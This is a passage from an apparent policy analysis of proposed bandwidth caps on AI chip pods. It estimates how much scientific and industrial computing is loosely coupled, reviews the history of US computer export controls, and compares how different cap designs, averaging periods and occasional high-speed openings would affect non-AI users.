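However, Cori's nodes were slow by current standards. Cori's total speed of about 30 petaFLOPS works out to 2.5 trillion operations per second per node, while each of SAKURAONE's H100s sustained 43 trillion in a standard test of 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 that did the work of 17 Cori nodes would also need the files of all 17.

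### Why a low average is not enough

Most of Cori's data moved during short busy periods. The table's figures for Haswell nodes imply that the quietest three quarters of the readings contributed at most 0.13 percentage points to the average of 0.74 percent, so the busiest quarter carried at least 82 percent of the traffic. A figure that describes nodes three quarters of the time leaves out the periods when a cap would slow them most.

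Two jobs with the same average transfer rate can also respond differently to a cap. Suppose a job computes for 99.5 seconds, then stops for half a second while it exchanges 8 GB with other nodes at 16 GB/s. Its average is 80 MB/s, which is below Lucid's cap. But at 125 MB/s the exchange takes 64 seconds, so the job runs about 1.6 times slower even with a rack's whole allowance to itself. An independent task that needs 8 GB of new input every 100 seconds has the same average, but the cap doesn't slow it because it can transfer data while it computes.

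A real example in the Princeton records is a four-node job, probably AI training, that filled each node's 100 Gb/s link for two seconds at a time and repeated this pattern for 12 hours. A two-second burst at that speed transfers 25 GB, which would take 200 seconds at Lucid's limit and almost seven hours at 1 MB/s. Lucid's cap would not apply to these exchanges, because all 16 of the job's GPUs would fit in one of its racks, but the job would make very little progress if each node were capped separately.

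Measurements over longer intervals hide such bursts. In the XSEDE records, the programs that used the network most averaged more than 1 GB/s, but Simakov and colleagues had only one reading every ten minutes and expected the peaks to be considerably higher. They also found that traffic varied widely between runs of the same program, including the weather model WRF and the molecular simulator AMBER. An operator therefore couldn't tell from a program's name whether a particular job would tolerate a cap.

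Measuring how long each job waits for data, or running a sample of jobs behind a slow link, would give better evidence of which jobs can run at full speed under a cap. The published records include neither kind of result. Average traffic can show that a job will slow down, because a job that must move more data than the cap allows will do so whatever its timing, but it can't show that a job will run at full speed.

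### Where job size misleads

A cap would hamper some one-node jobs because they read very large files, as genome analyses do and particle physics jobs can. IN2P3's 96.6 percent therefore shows that the centre's jobs are independent, but they may still not fit within a cap. Its dataset records how much each job wrote to disk but not how much it read. A one-node job can also be a short test of a program that will later run on hundreds of nodes, and being able to run the test is of little use if the cap stops the full run.

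Data from Cori provide a rough check on whether small jobs move less data. Haswell nodes assigned to jobs that used at least four nodes and ran for at least two hours used an average of 0.85 percent of their network capacity, compared with 0.74 percent for all Haswell nodes. The difference is small, probably because the counters include file traffic, which small jobs also generate.

The opposite error is to treat every job on several nodes as tightly coupled. Gadioli and colleagues' drug screen scored molecules independently but ran in jobs of 32 nodes, so anyone classifying jobs by node count would group it with the weather simulations. Researchers often bundle independent tasks because a centre's rules encourage it. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes three job classes on Polaris, a supercomputer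 at Argonne National Laboratory with 560 nodes of four A100s each. The smallest class starts at ten nodes, so a user with thousands of one-GPU tasks would have to group at least 40 of them to fill a job in that class.

Other jobs communicate heavily but would fit inside a pod. One of Scher and Thiergart's 128-GPU pods could hold 16 of SAKURAONE's nodes. Jobs on 16 or fewer nodes used 26.7 percent of the cluster's GPU time, about 15 times the share of one-node jobs. Most jobs on Polaris use 10 to 24 nodes, or 40 to 96 GPUs, so they would fit too, although larger jobs use most of its node-hours. But a one-node Perlmutter job that used all four GPUs would have to spread over two of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's capped two-GPU nodes.

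### How centres shape their own records

A centre's rules and hardware influence which jobs people submit, so the rise in XSEDE's one-node share from 5 to 21 percent doesn't show that science itself became more loosely coupled. The share grew partly because two of XSEDE's newer machines, Comet and Bridges, let small jobs share a node, and partly because nodes gained more and faster cores. Stampede had 16 cores per node, while the Knights Landing nodes of its successor had 68, so some jobs that once needed four nodes could fit on one. XSEDE also retired Kraken, which ran very large jobs, and Blue Waters, a supercomputer outside these records, took on some of the largest work.

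At Princeton, the median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that this difference pushes users toward single-GPU jobs. Some of those users might prefer more GPUs and a faster result, so the 74 percent figure may overstate how much of the demand is naturally independent.

Centres with fast networks attract the work that needs them and have little reason to make anyone work without one. If a cap made tightly coupled jobs impractical, some scientists would rewrite their programs, as Folding@home's founders did with protein simulations, but records from uncapped machines can't show how many would succeed.

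### Missing industries and uncovered processors

Hardly any of this evidence comes from industry. SAKURAONE belongs to a company, but its records cover a single project by a single customer. Petrobras uses most of its computing capacity for seismic processing, but without job records, outsiders can't tell how much of that is migration and how much is inversion, which is more tightly coupled. The evidence also doesn't cover film studios, drug companies or AI inference, which usually runs as a continuous service rather than a series of jobs. The gap in inference data matters less because the designers of the caps intend to spare inference.

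Much of the loosely coupled work in these records would also fall outside a rule that covers only AI chips. IN2P3's high-throughput partition has no GPUs, and the whole centre had only 72 older V100s by the end of 2024. Cori had no GPUs, and most XSEDE computing ran on ordinary processors.

Perlmutter is more informative because much of the work on its AI chips isn't AI. Forty-four percent of its GPU jobs used only the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which is common in science but not in AI. Another 18 percent used both those circuits and tensor cores, which speed up matrix calculations. A cap on A100s would therefore affect many scientists whose work doesn't involve language models.

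### A range for AI chips

The evidence suggests that roughly 4 to 20 percent of machine time on a large GPU supercomputer shared by many scientists is loosely coupled. Both ends of that range come from Perlmutter. XSEDE's figure of 21 percent is close to the top, although it describes older machines with mostly CPUs. Counting bundled independent tasks would raise the estimate, and excluding one-node jobs with large files would lower it. Data from the Princeton cluster suggest a share of around three quarters for smaller university systems where few people run multi-node jobs, but they cover only ten days at one university.

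The loosely coupled share across all AI chips is probably lower than Perlmutter's. One large AI data centre can have about 14 times as many accelerators as Perlmutter and over 300 times as many as the Princeton cluster. If the machines that companies use to develop models resemble SAKURAONE, one-node jobs take about 2 percent of their time, and jobs of up to four nodes take less than 5 percent. Most of the rest is the training that a cap is supposed to restrict. The loosely coupled share of non-AI work on these chips would be a more useful figure for estimating the harm to other users, but no published record separates it out.

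## How export controls have treated loosely connected computers

Regulators have had to tell loosely connected computers from tightly connected ones before. The United States has long required licences for selling powerful computers to some countries, partly to hinder nuclear weapons design. Officials decided that a room full of ordinary computers on a network did not count as one powerful computer. The history of these rules shows where officials drew the line and how well it held up, but it can't show how a workload would cope with an interconnect cap, because export rules restrict who may buy a machine and leave its links at full speed.

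### Clusters and the controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s, Goodman, Wolcott and colleagues at Stanford University wrote two studies of whether export controls on supercomputers could still work. The first, *Building on the Basics*, found that governments could not effectively control exports of some computers and tried to define the limits of what they could control.

The second, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, gave three conditions for effective controls: some problems of great importance to national security cannot be solved well without high-performance computers, countries of concern have the skills to pursue those problems, and the computers have features that make them controllable. The study called controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", because few applications still clearly met all three.

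Clusters of ordinary computers made these conditions easier to get around. A government that could not buy a supercomputer could buy hundreds of small machines, none of which needed a licence, and connect them. Such a cluster would be slow at tightly coupled simulations, but export controls were unlikely to stop anyone from running independent tasks on it.

The control list made a similar distinction. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the American list from about 2001, used a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and controlled computers above 6,500. When special hardware joined processors with separate memories, the exporter multiplied each additional processor's rating by a weight and added up the results:

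weight = w × min(S/20, 1)

S is the total speed of the processor's links in MB/s, and w fell from 0.75 for the first 32 processors to 0.30 for those after the 256th. In machines with fast processors, slow links did not reduce the weights of the first twelve. Exporters did not add together the performance of processors connected only by a local network.

The kind of network affected a machine's rating far more than the network's speed did. For example, 256 processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS each would together rate about 130,000 MTOPS if connected by special links of 20 MB/s or more, and about 70,000 if those links ran at 10 MB/s. On an ordinary local network, the same processors would rate 1,000, well under the limit.

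### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2006 the United States replaced this measure with a simpler one, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, had agreed to APP in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the growth of clusters built from off-the-shelf parts as one reason for the change. The old formula overstated the performance of these clusters relative to vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a long list of numbers.

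The new formula is a weighted sum over the processors in a computer:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

Under the formula's notes, exporters must add up processors joined by specially designed hardware, but not those connected by local or wide area networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through an example, a cluster of four-processor servers on Ethernet, the standard office network. Each processor performs two operations per cycle at 2.6 GHz, or 0.0052 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 0.3 and then by four gives 0.00624 WT. The whole cluster gets this rating, however many servers it has, because only the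 fastest node counts.

The Cray XT3 used processors with the same rating, but Cray's own network connected them, so all of them counted toward its rating. It would pass the limit at its 481st processor, and with 4,096 processors it rated 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit. An Ethernet cluster with as many processors would have the same peak speed but about a thousandth of the rating, and it would stay under the limit however many processors it had.

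| Machine in the guide | Processors | Connection between nodes | Processors that count | Rating (WT) | Rating if all counted (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity cluster | 4,096 (any number gives the same rating) | Ethernet | 4 | 0.00624 | 6.39 |
| HP zx6000 | 128 | Myrinet | 2 | 0.0036 | 0.23 |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 10,240 | InfiniBand and Ethernet | 512 | 0.98 | 19.7 |
| IBM BlueGene/L | 4,096 | IBM's own | 4,096 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
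| Cray XT3 | 4,096 | Cray's own | 4,096 | 6.39 | 6.39 |
| NEC SX-8 (vector) | 512 | NEC's own | 512 | 7.37 | 7.37 |

The exemption spared ordinary users from the controls. Each server in the guide's cluster rated less than a hundredth of the limit, so a foreign university could keep buying more of them without getting any closer to it. The exemption also did little to weaken the controls, since Chinese clusters built from commodity parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited those clusters when it explained the 0.75 WT limit.

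Exporters could usually work out a rating from published specifications, without running tests. Officials had also heard proposals to add link bandwidth to the formula, but they objected that the alternatives to the old measure were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

The exemption is a precedent for treating loosely connected computers differently, but it gives little guidance on where to set an interconnect cap. The "loosely connected" computers of 2006 were much better connected than current proposals would allow. The guide's example of a cheap network is Gigabit Ethernet, which carries 125 MB/s to each four-processor server. Lucid Computing would allow the same 125 MB/s to a rack of 72 GPUs. If those were H100s as fast as SAKURAONE's, the rack would have about 1/150,000 of the server's bandwidth per 64-bit operation.

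### When ordinary networks became fast

The Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to treat InfiniBand as an ordinary network, like Ethernet, because it was an industry standard. SGI's Altix 4700 had up to 20 nodes of 512 processors each. SGI's own network connected the processors within a node, but InfiniBand and Ethernet connected the nodes, so a machine with 10,240 processors had the same rating as one with 512.

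As standard networks improved, the exemption covered better-connected machines without a change in its wording. The eight-GPU server that Cisco describes has 3,200 times the bandwidth of Gigabit Ethernet. TotalEnergies's Pangea 5 will use InfiniBand, so by the guide's interpretation only one of its nodes would count.

A fixed speed limit catches more and more ordinary equipment as technology improves, until someone raises it, whereas a rule that exempts whatever is ordinary grows looser. The list from about 2001 controlled some equipment for connecting computers at more than 1.25 GB/s (10 Gb/s), although it excluded network cards. A single data-centre GPU now commonly gets a connection 40 times as fast.

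American rules still require exporters to state a computer's APP when they apply for licences to send it to certain countries, according to a copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. The highest rating that AMD (2026) publishes for its server processors is 5.391 WT, for the EPYC 9965, so this single chip rates nearly as high as the guide's Cray with 4,096 processors.

The limits have risen too. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers* sets a limit of 70 WT, 93 times the 2006 limit. AMD rates only single processors, so its figures don't show whether the network exemption has changed since 2006. If it hasn't, a thousand servers with two EPYC 9965s each would have a peak speed of about 36 petaFLOPS, more than Cori, but would rate only 10.8 WT.

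The exemption would help GPU clusters less, because a single node is now so powerful. Eight H100s running at SAKURAONE's measured speed would rate about 103 WT, and their peak speed, which the formula uses, is higher still. NVLink is NVIDIA's own technology, so all eight would presumably count together, putting a single server over the 70 WT limit.

The United States later added a rule for supercomputers in China that is based on what the buyer intends to build. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricts certain items if they are destined for a supercomputer there. A buyer can't avoid such a rule by choosing a standard network, but to enforce it, officials have to find out what the parts are for.

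### The 2022 limit on chip-to-chip speed

The same rule introduced controls on AI chips. APP would have been a poor measure for these because it counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which AI rarely uses. A chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, no matter how fast it is at other arithmetic.

The new control applied only to chips that reached both a computing performance limit and a communication limit. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the communication limit as 600 GB/s, summed in both directions across all the chip's connections except those to its working memory. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* lists a lower tier, which covered chips with either a speed of 150 GB/s or modest computing performance.

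According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials assumed that AI capability depended on both the power of each chip and the ability to connect many of them, so a powerful chip with slower links would be less of a concern. Interconnect caps rest on similar reasoning, but they limit traffic at the edge of a pod, whereas the export controls limited what each chip could do.

NVIDIA responded with versions of its chips for the Chinese market that stayed below the limit. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was a similar variant of the H100.

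The slower links should have made almost no difference to loosely coupled work. A program that runs on one GPU doesn't use the links to other GPUs, so an A800 should score molecules or render a frame as fast as an otherwise identical A100. This is an inference from the design, not a benchmark result. Even the fastest genome analysis considered earlier reads only 1.4 TB per accelerator-day, or 16 MB/s on average, which is 1/25,000 of 400 GB/s.

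But the limit also did too little to hinder AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed from the criteria in October of that year. CSIS gives two reasons the old limit failed. Developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which was inefficient but workable. Manufacturers could also understate a chip's link speed, or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

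The 2023 rule kept a limit on total computing performance and added one on performance density, or performance divided by the chip's area. Export Compliance Daily reports that an official described the density limit as a way to stop buyers from stringing smaller chips together to get similar performance. The bureau said it needed the wider controls because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI.

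After this change, slow links no longer exempted a chip. A Chinese laboratory that wanted A800s for drug screening faced the same restrictions as a company that wanted them for training a language model, although the laboratory had no use for fast links.

A much lower link limit might have separated the two, since 400 GB/s is 3,200 times what Lucid would allow for a whole rack. But a limit that low on every chip would also slow the links inside each pod, which the recent proposals do not restrict.

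## Which cap rules spare this work and which do not

What else can run on a capped pod depends on more than the bandwidth limit. An agreement must also specify which chips it covers, how many may share a pod, which traffic counts toward the limit and what software the pod may run. Some of these choices would greatly hinder scientists and film studios while adding little to the cap's effect on AI training.

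### Covered chips and exempt sites

Scher and Thiergart take their definition of an AI chip from the American export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether its maker markets it for data centres. The marketing test could matter a lot to studios, because a workstation card and a data-centre card can contain much the same chip.

An agreement could also exempt sites that have few AI chips. Scher and Thiergart mention possible thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100s without choosing one. At 16-bit precision, Princeton's 319 A100s are about as fast as 100 H100s, so they would be exempt under any of these thresholds. Perlmutter's 7,168 A100s are about as fast as 2,300 H100s, so they would be exempt only under the two higher thresholds.

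Such an exemption might not last. Scher and Thiergart think a state could spread a secret training run over 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by two-thirds each year. If a threshold of 1,000 H100s fell at that rate, it would cover the Princeton cluster in about two years.

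More scientists may end up using covered chips. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) argues that AI now dominates demand for computing, and that scientists will probably have to run their work on systems not intended for it.

### Pod size and broken chips

Scher and Thiergart chose pods of 128 GPUs to suit inference, but they also suggest that pods of four could stop a data centre from serving very large models. Four GPUs are enough to analyse a genome or screen molecules, but not to run a weather forecast that needs 64.

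If pods shrank from 128 GPUs to 4 and each pod kept the same 125 KB/s cap, each GPU's daily allowance would rise from 84 MB to 2.7 GB. Independent tasks would benefit, but those that share a large file would benefit less because every pod would need its own copy.

Chip failures also affect a fixed pod. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a noticeable share of chips in large clusters fail, and that nobody has yet settled how to admit a replacement securely. Without replacements, a 128-GPU pod that loses one chip can still run 127 independent tasks, but it can run only one 64-GPU forecast at a time instead of two.

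### Which traffic counts

The caps proposed by Lucid Computing and by Scher and Thiergart would count everything that crosses the edge of a pod, including files from storage. O'Gara and colleagues' adjustable cap applies to data moving between chips, and each chip checks another's cryptographic identity before exchanging data with it. A storage system is not an AI chip, so reading files presumably wouldn't count toward this cap. A genome analysis could then read hundreds of gigabytes a day without slowing down.

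This kind of cap is harder to enforce. Switches and network cards only have information about the devices directly attached to them, according to O'Gara and colleagues, while the management software that covers a whole cluster may be easy to tamper with. Counting every byte at one point is simpler, and it protects privacy because the counter never has to read the data. An exemption for files would require a way to confirm that the exempt link carries only files, especially if many pods share one storage system.

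### Data going in and data coming out

A rule that treats incoming and outgoing data differently would help much of this work. Scher and Thiergart raise the idea for AI models that take in images, since a cap on output alone would let those models receive large inputs.

The same rule would still slow training in which pods exchange gradients, because each pod sends about as much as it receives. In Scher and Thiergart's low-communication example, a pod sends 8.12 GB after every 620 seconds of computing. At 125 KB/s, sending it takes 18 hours, about 105 times as long as the computing, however fast incoming data arrives. This calculation covers only one way of dividing training, and Scher and Thiergart say a proper limit would have to consider others.

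The table shows what would happen if the cap applied only to outgoing data. It assumes that a drug screen returns its top-scoring 0.1% and that each GPU renders one film frame per hour.

| Work | Input per accelerator-day | Output per accelerator-day | Output compared with Scher and Thiergart's 84 MB | Output compared with Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 43 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug screen, library read again for each pocket | 38 GB | 3 MB | 4% | Under 0.01% |
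| Protein simulation, protein only, one snapshot per nanosecond | A few MB | 28 MB | 33% | 0.06% |
| Film frames, scene cached and compressed | 14 GB | 1.7 GB | 20 times | 4% |
| Whole genomes on two V100s | 350 GB | 2.1 GB | 25 times | 5% |

If input did not count toward the cap, all four would run at full speed under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure. Under Scher and Thiergart's, the drug screen would go from unworkable to unaffected, but the finished frames and full lists of variants would still be too large. A laboratory that sent out only the few variants of medical interest would have no trouble.

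Full-waveform inversion gains nothing from such a rule, because each pod sends out as much as it receives.

### The averaging period

Lucid would average a pod's traffic over 60 seconds, so a rack could receive up to 7.5 GB in any minute. Lucid's design brief also mentions a possible one-hour interval, which would allow 450 GB at any point within the hour.

If all 72 GPUs in a rack each needed a new 2 GB batch of microscope images at once, the 144 GB would take 19 minutes to arrive under the one-minute rule. Under the one-hour rule, it could arrive in three seconds over a 400 Gb/s link. Both rules allow the same daily total, so the choice makes little difference to a laboratory that fetches its images in advance. The longer period mainly helps people who can't predict what data they will need.

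Averaging over a long period also makes bursts harder to see, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin detected DiLoCo training by its bursts. They found that an alarm based on the volume of data moved in an hour was more reliable than one based on momentary speed, which is noisy.

### Loading a model in 75 days

The designers themselves recognized the problem of large inputs. At 125 KB/s, the 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to reach a pod. Scher and Thiergart write, "Compute would be unusable if this limit was imposed naively." Harack, Trager and colleagues call the limit "surprisingly low" in *Verification for International AI Governance* and agree that operators would need another way to load models.

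Scher and Thiergart would open the fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours, but they don't say for how long. Loading Llama's 810 GB at 400 Gb/s takes 16 seconds. Even an opening that short would help other users, since 810 GB shared among 128 GPUs over two days is 3.2 GB per GPU per day, 38 times what the slow connection carries.

More generally, if the pod has N GPUs, S bytes of free disk space and a connection of R bytes per second that opens for w seconds every P days, then

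allowance per accelerator-day = min(S, Rw)/(NP)

Either disk space or time limits the allowance, whichever runs out first. The table assumes 128 GPUs in 16 servers, an opening every two days, and enough disk space to use each opening in full.

| Length of opening | Data loaded at 400 Gb/s | Disk space needed per server | Allowance per accelerator-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 TB | 190 GB | 12 GB |
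| 10 minutes | 30 TB | 1.9 TB | 120 GB |
| 30 minutes | 90 TB | 5.6 TB | 350 GB |
| 1 hour | 180 TB | 11 TB | 700 GB |

Suppose a sequencing centre fills such a pod with genome analysis, running at the speed of the two-V100 set-up. The work needs 350 GB per accelerator-day, 4,200 times what the slow connection carries. In a half-hour opening, the pod could take in 1,800 genomes, enough to keep every GPU busy for two days. The results, about 540 GB, would leave in 11 seconds at the next opening. The connection would be open 1 percent of the time, but the work would run at essentially full speed.

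The disks are essential. Each server would have to write about 3 GB/s during the opening and hold 5.6 TB, well below the 32 TB in DUG's seismic machines. If the whole pod had only the 4 TB that Lucid allots a rack, it could hold only 80 genomes. The GPUs would finish those in about two hours and sit idle for the other 46 hours.

An occasional opening should also help training less than a higher permanent cap would. The 90 TB averages 520 MB/s over two days, and a permanent cap that high would not slow Scher and Thiergart's low-communication example. But two days is about 28,000 training steps at Llama's pace, while pods in the DiLoCo experiments they cite exchanged data at least every 500 steps. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, results were already worse with exchanges every 500 steps than every 125. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of the openings to future work, so the effect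 on training still needs testing.

### Disks inside the pod

How much storage a pod can safely have depends on the rest of the design. Lucid relies partly on each pod having too little memory to hold a full training copy of a very large model, so its brief recommends that operators declare their local disks and that inspectors enforce a limit. Nine of DUG's machines, with a total of 72 GPUs, have 288 TB of flash storage, 72 times Lucid's allotment. Allowing that much would weaken this safeguard, although disks are far slower than the memory normally used for training.

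Scher and Thiergart's cap doesn't depend on a shortage of memory, so large disks should weaken it less. With plenty of storage and an occasional opening, batch users would therefore do better under their design than the bandwidth figures alone suggest.

### Pods that may only answer model requests

Lucid's bandwidth cap is the loosest of the three, but its other rules exclude nearly all the work discussed so far. Each pod must be a "pure inference appliance" that receives requests for an approved model and returns the answers. It can't open its own connection to a database or run a web search. Lucid expects the rule to disrupt work that needs direct access to stored data, newly installed software, interactive debugging or custom GPU code.

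That list describes ordinary scientific computing, because batch systems exist to run users' own programs. A drug screen that sends out 3 MB a day and a Monte Carlo simulation that sends out three numbers would both be barred from these pods.

Random routing also makes caching harder. Lucid's router sends each request to a randomly chosen pod in a group of at least 100, but caching depends on sending related tasks to the machine that already has their data. If a studio could somehow submit the 120 frames of the Moana shot as requests to 100 pods, the frames would land on about 70 of them, and each of those pods would need its own copy of the island.

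Scientific work that is already done through model requests might still qualify. Lucid says classification is relatively easy to fit into its design. If the microscope laboratory analysed its images with an approved neural network, a full rack would need only about 7 MB/s, far below the cap of 125 MB/s. If it used conventional software, it would have to run the analysis elsewhere.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes another inference-only design, intended to keep AI systems secure. It notes that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make such centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A few such specialised sites would hardly affect scientists, but Lucid's rule would affect them much more because it is meant for declared AI data centres in general.

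### What a looser cap gives up

Raising the bandwidth cap is the most obvious way to help data-heavy work, but it quickly makes the cap less effective. Scher and Thiergart assumed that low-communication training would need 13.1 MB/s per pod. The next table shows the permanent cap a 128-GPU pod would need to run each workload at full speed, and how much that cap would still slow low-communication training.

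| Workload | Cap needed per 128-GPU pod | Remaining slowdown of low-communication training |
|---|---|---|
| Protein simulation, smallest output | 41 KB/s (under the proposed 125 KB/s) | 105 times |
| Drug screen, compact text | 210 KB/s | 63 times |
| Drug screen, atom positions read once | 3.9 MB/s | 3.4 times |
| Film frames, scene cached and compressed | 21 MB/s | None |
| Whole genomes on two V100s | 520 MB/s | None |

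A small increase in the cap would be enough for the leanest drug screen and still leave a large penalty for training. Film rendering would need a cap so high that the training penalty disappears. The 13.1 MB/s figure is rough, and Scher and Thiergart call the adjustment behind it a large source of error. If training methods improve further, even the small increase could become too generous.

Lucid has more room to raise its cap because it doesn't rely on bandwidth limits alone. It estimates that its rules together would make training a model ten times the size of today's largest at least 350 times as expensive, and that this multiple is inversely proportional to the cap. Raising the cap by a factor of 2.4, enough for a rack full of genome analysis at V100 speeds, would leave a multiple of about 146. But the other rules that make a higher cap possible also exclude genome analysis.

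Some AI development is also loosely coupled and could continue under any of these caps. Developers can use a finished model to write training examples for the next one, and each group of chips can write its examples independently. Scher and Thiergart warn that producing such data could become most of the cost of training. A cap's effect on a whole project depends on how much of the computing it slows. If it made a tenth of the computing 100 times slower and didn't affect the rest, the project would take about 11 times as long. If it slowed only a hundredth of the computing by that much, the project would take about twice as long.

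Sarbakysh and Moskvin raise a similar concern about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because most of the computing goes into the attempts. A cap based on counting bytes can't separate reinforcement learning from scientific computing, since in both, chips run independently and send out small results.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that most pods could handle only text, while a few that need more data would accept extra oversight. A university could run its data-heavy work on those few pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a cap can be combined with other checks, such as reports from the chips themselves. They would also let an operator negotiate a higher limit by showing that its inference needs one. They mention only inference, but an operator could make the same case for a drug screen.

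They also propose a trusted server that would check a model before passing it to the pod at high speed. This suits models better than scientific data, because an operator may load the same model hundreds of times after one check, while every genome is a new file. In the earlier example, the server would have to examine 90 TB of patients' DNA every two days, and hospitals would want to know who controlled it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's simpler suggestion, allowing occasional bursts, avoids that problem but gives inspectors less information about what entered the pod.

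### Living with a cap on a shared machine

The paperwork and equipment could matter as much as the bandwidth to a centre whose machine serves many kinds of users. LLNL, the nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, told suppliers in a request for information that it expects to couple large sets of simulations tightly with AI training. The simulations could run on separate pods, but their output has to reach the training system quickly and repeatedly. A cap on the link between the pods and the training system would delay every round, even if the training was small enough to be allowed.

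A switch like Scher and Thiergart's would let a centre change which pods it caps as its job queue changes. Harack and colleagues note that operators could just as easily reconfigure such hardware to break the rules, so monitoring would have to be comprehensive. They also advise states to keep AI hardware away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors are least welcome. A weapons laboratory that runs AI and simulations on the same machine can't easily follow that advice.

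Millions of AI chips already exist, and Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections of all of them infeasible. They would have inspectors check each data centre thoroughly at the start, then return at random, after maintenance or when another state asks. Local disks would add to the work, because inspectors would have to count them and might have to approve replacements. Scher and Thiergart expect the networking equipment to be cheap to develop but say the physical security could be expensive. A small university cluster would have to spread that cost over far fewer GPUs than an AI company would.

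A software monitor is much cheaper. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a small version takes a couple of person-weeks to install. However, theirs watched only the connections their tests used, and a complete one would have to cover every network card.

Cheap monitors can still produce many false alarms. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor goes off when a node moves more than 2 GB in an hour. Half the time, a Haswell node on the Cori supercomputer moved data faster than 1.6 MB/s (5.8 GB an hour). On a machine like that, the alarm would go off constantly during normal work, and an operator would have to explain the traffic of thousands of nodes or ask for a higher threshold.

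Scher and Thiergart describe a more discriminating method, in which inspectors briefly see the code of an approved job, record its pattern of power use and traffic, and later check that the chips still match it. They expect this to work well where most chips run a few standard AI models. But inspectors would need to see code again for every new type of job. That could happen often on a shared research cluster like Princeton's, which researchers from 12 departments used in ten days.
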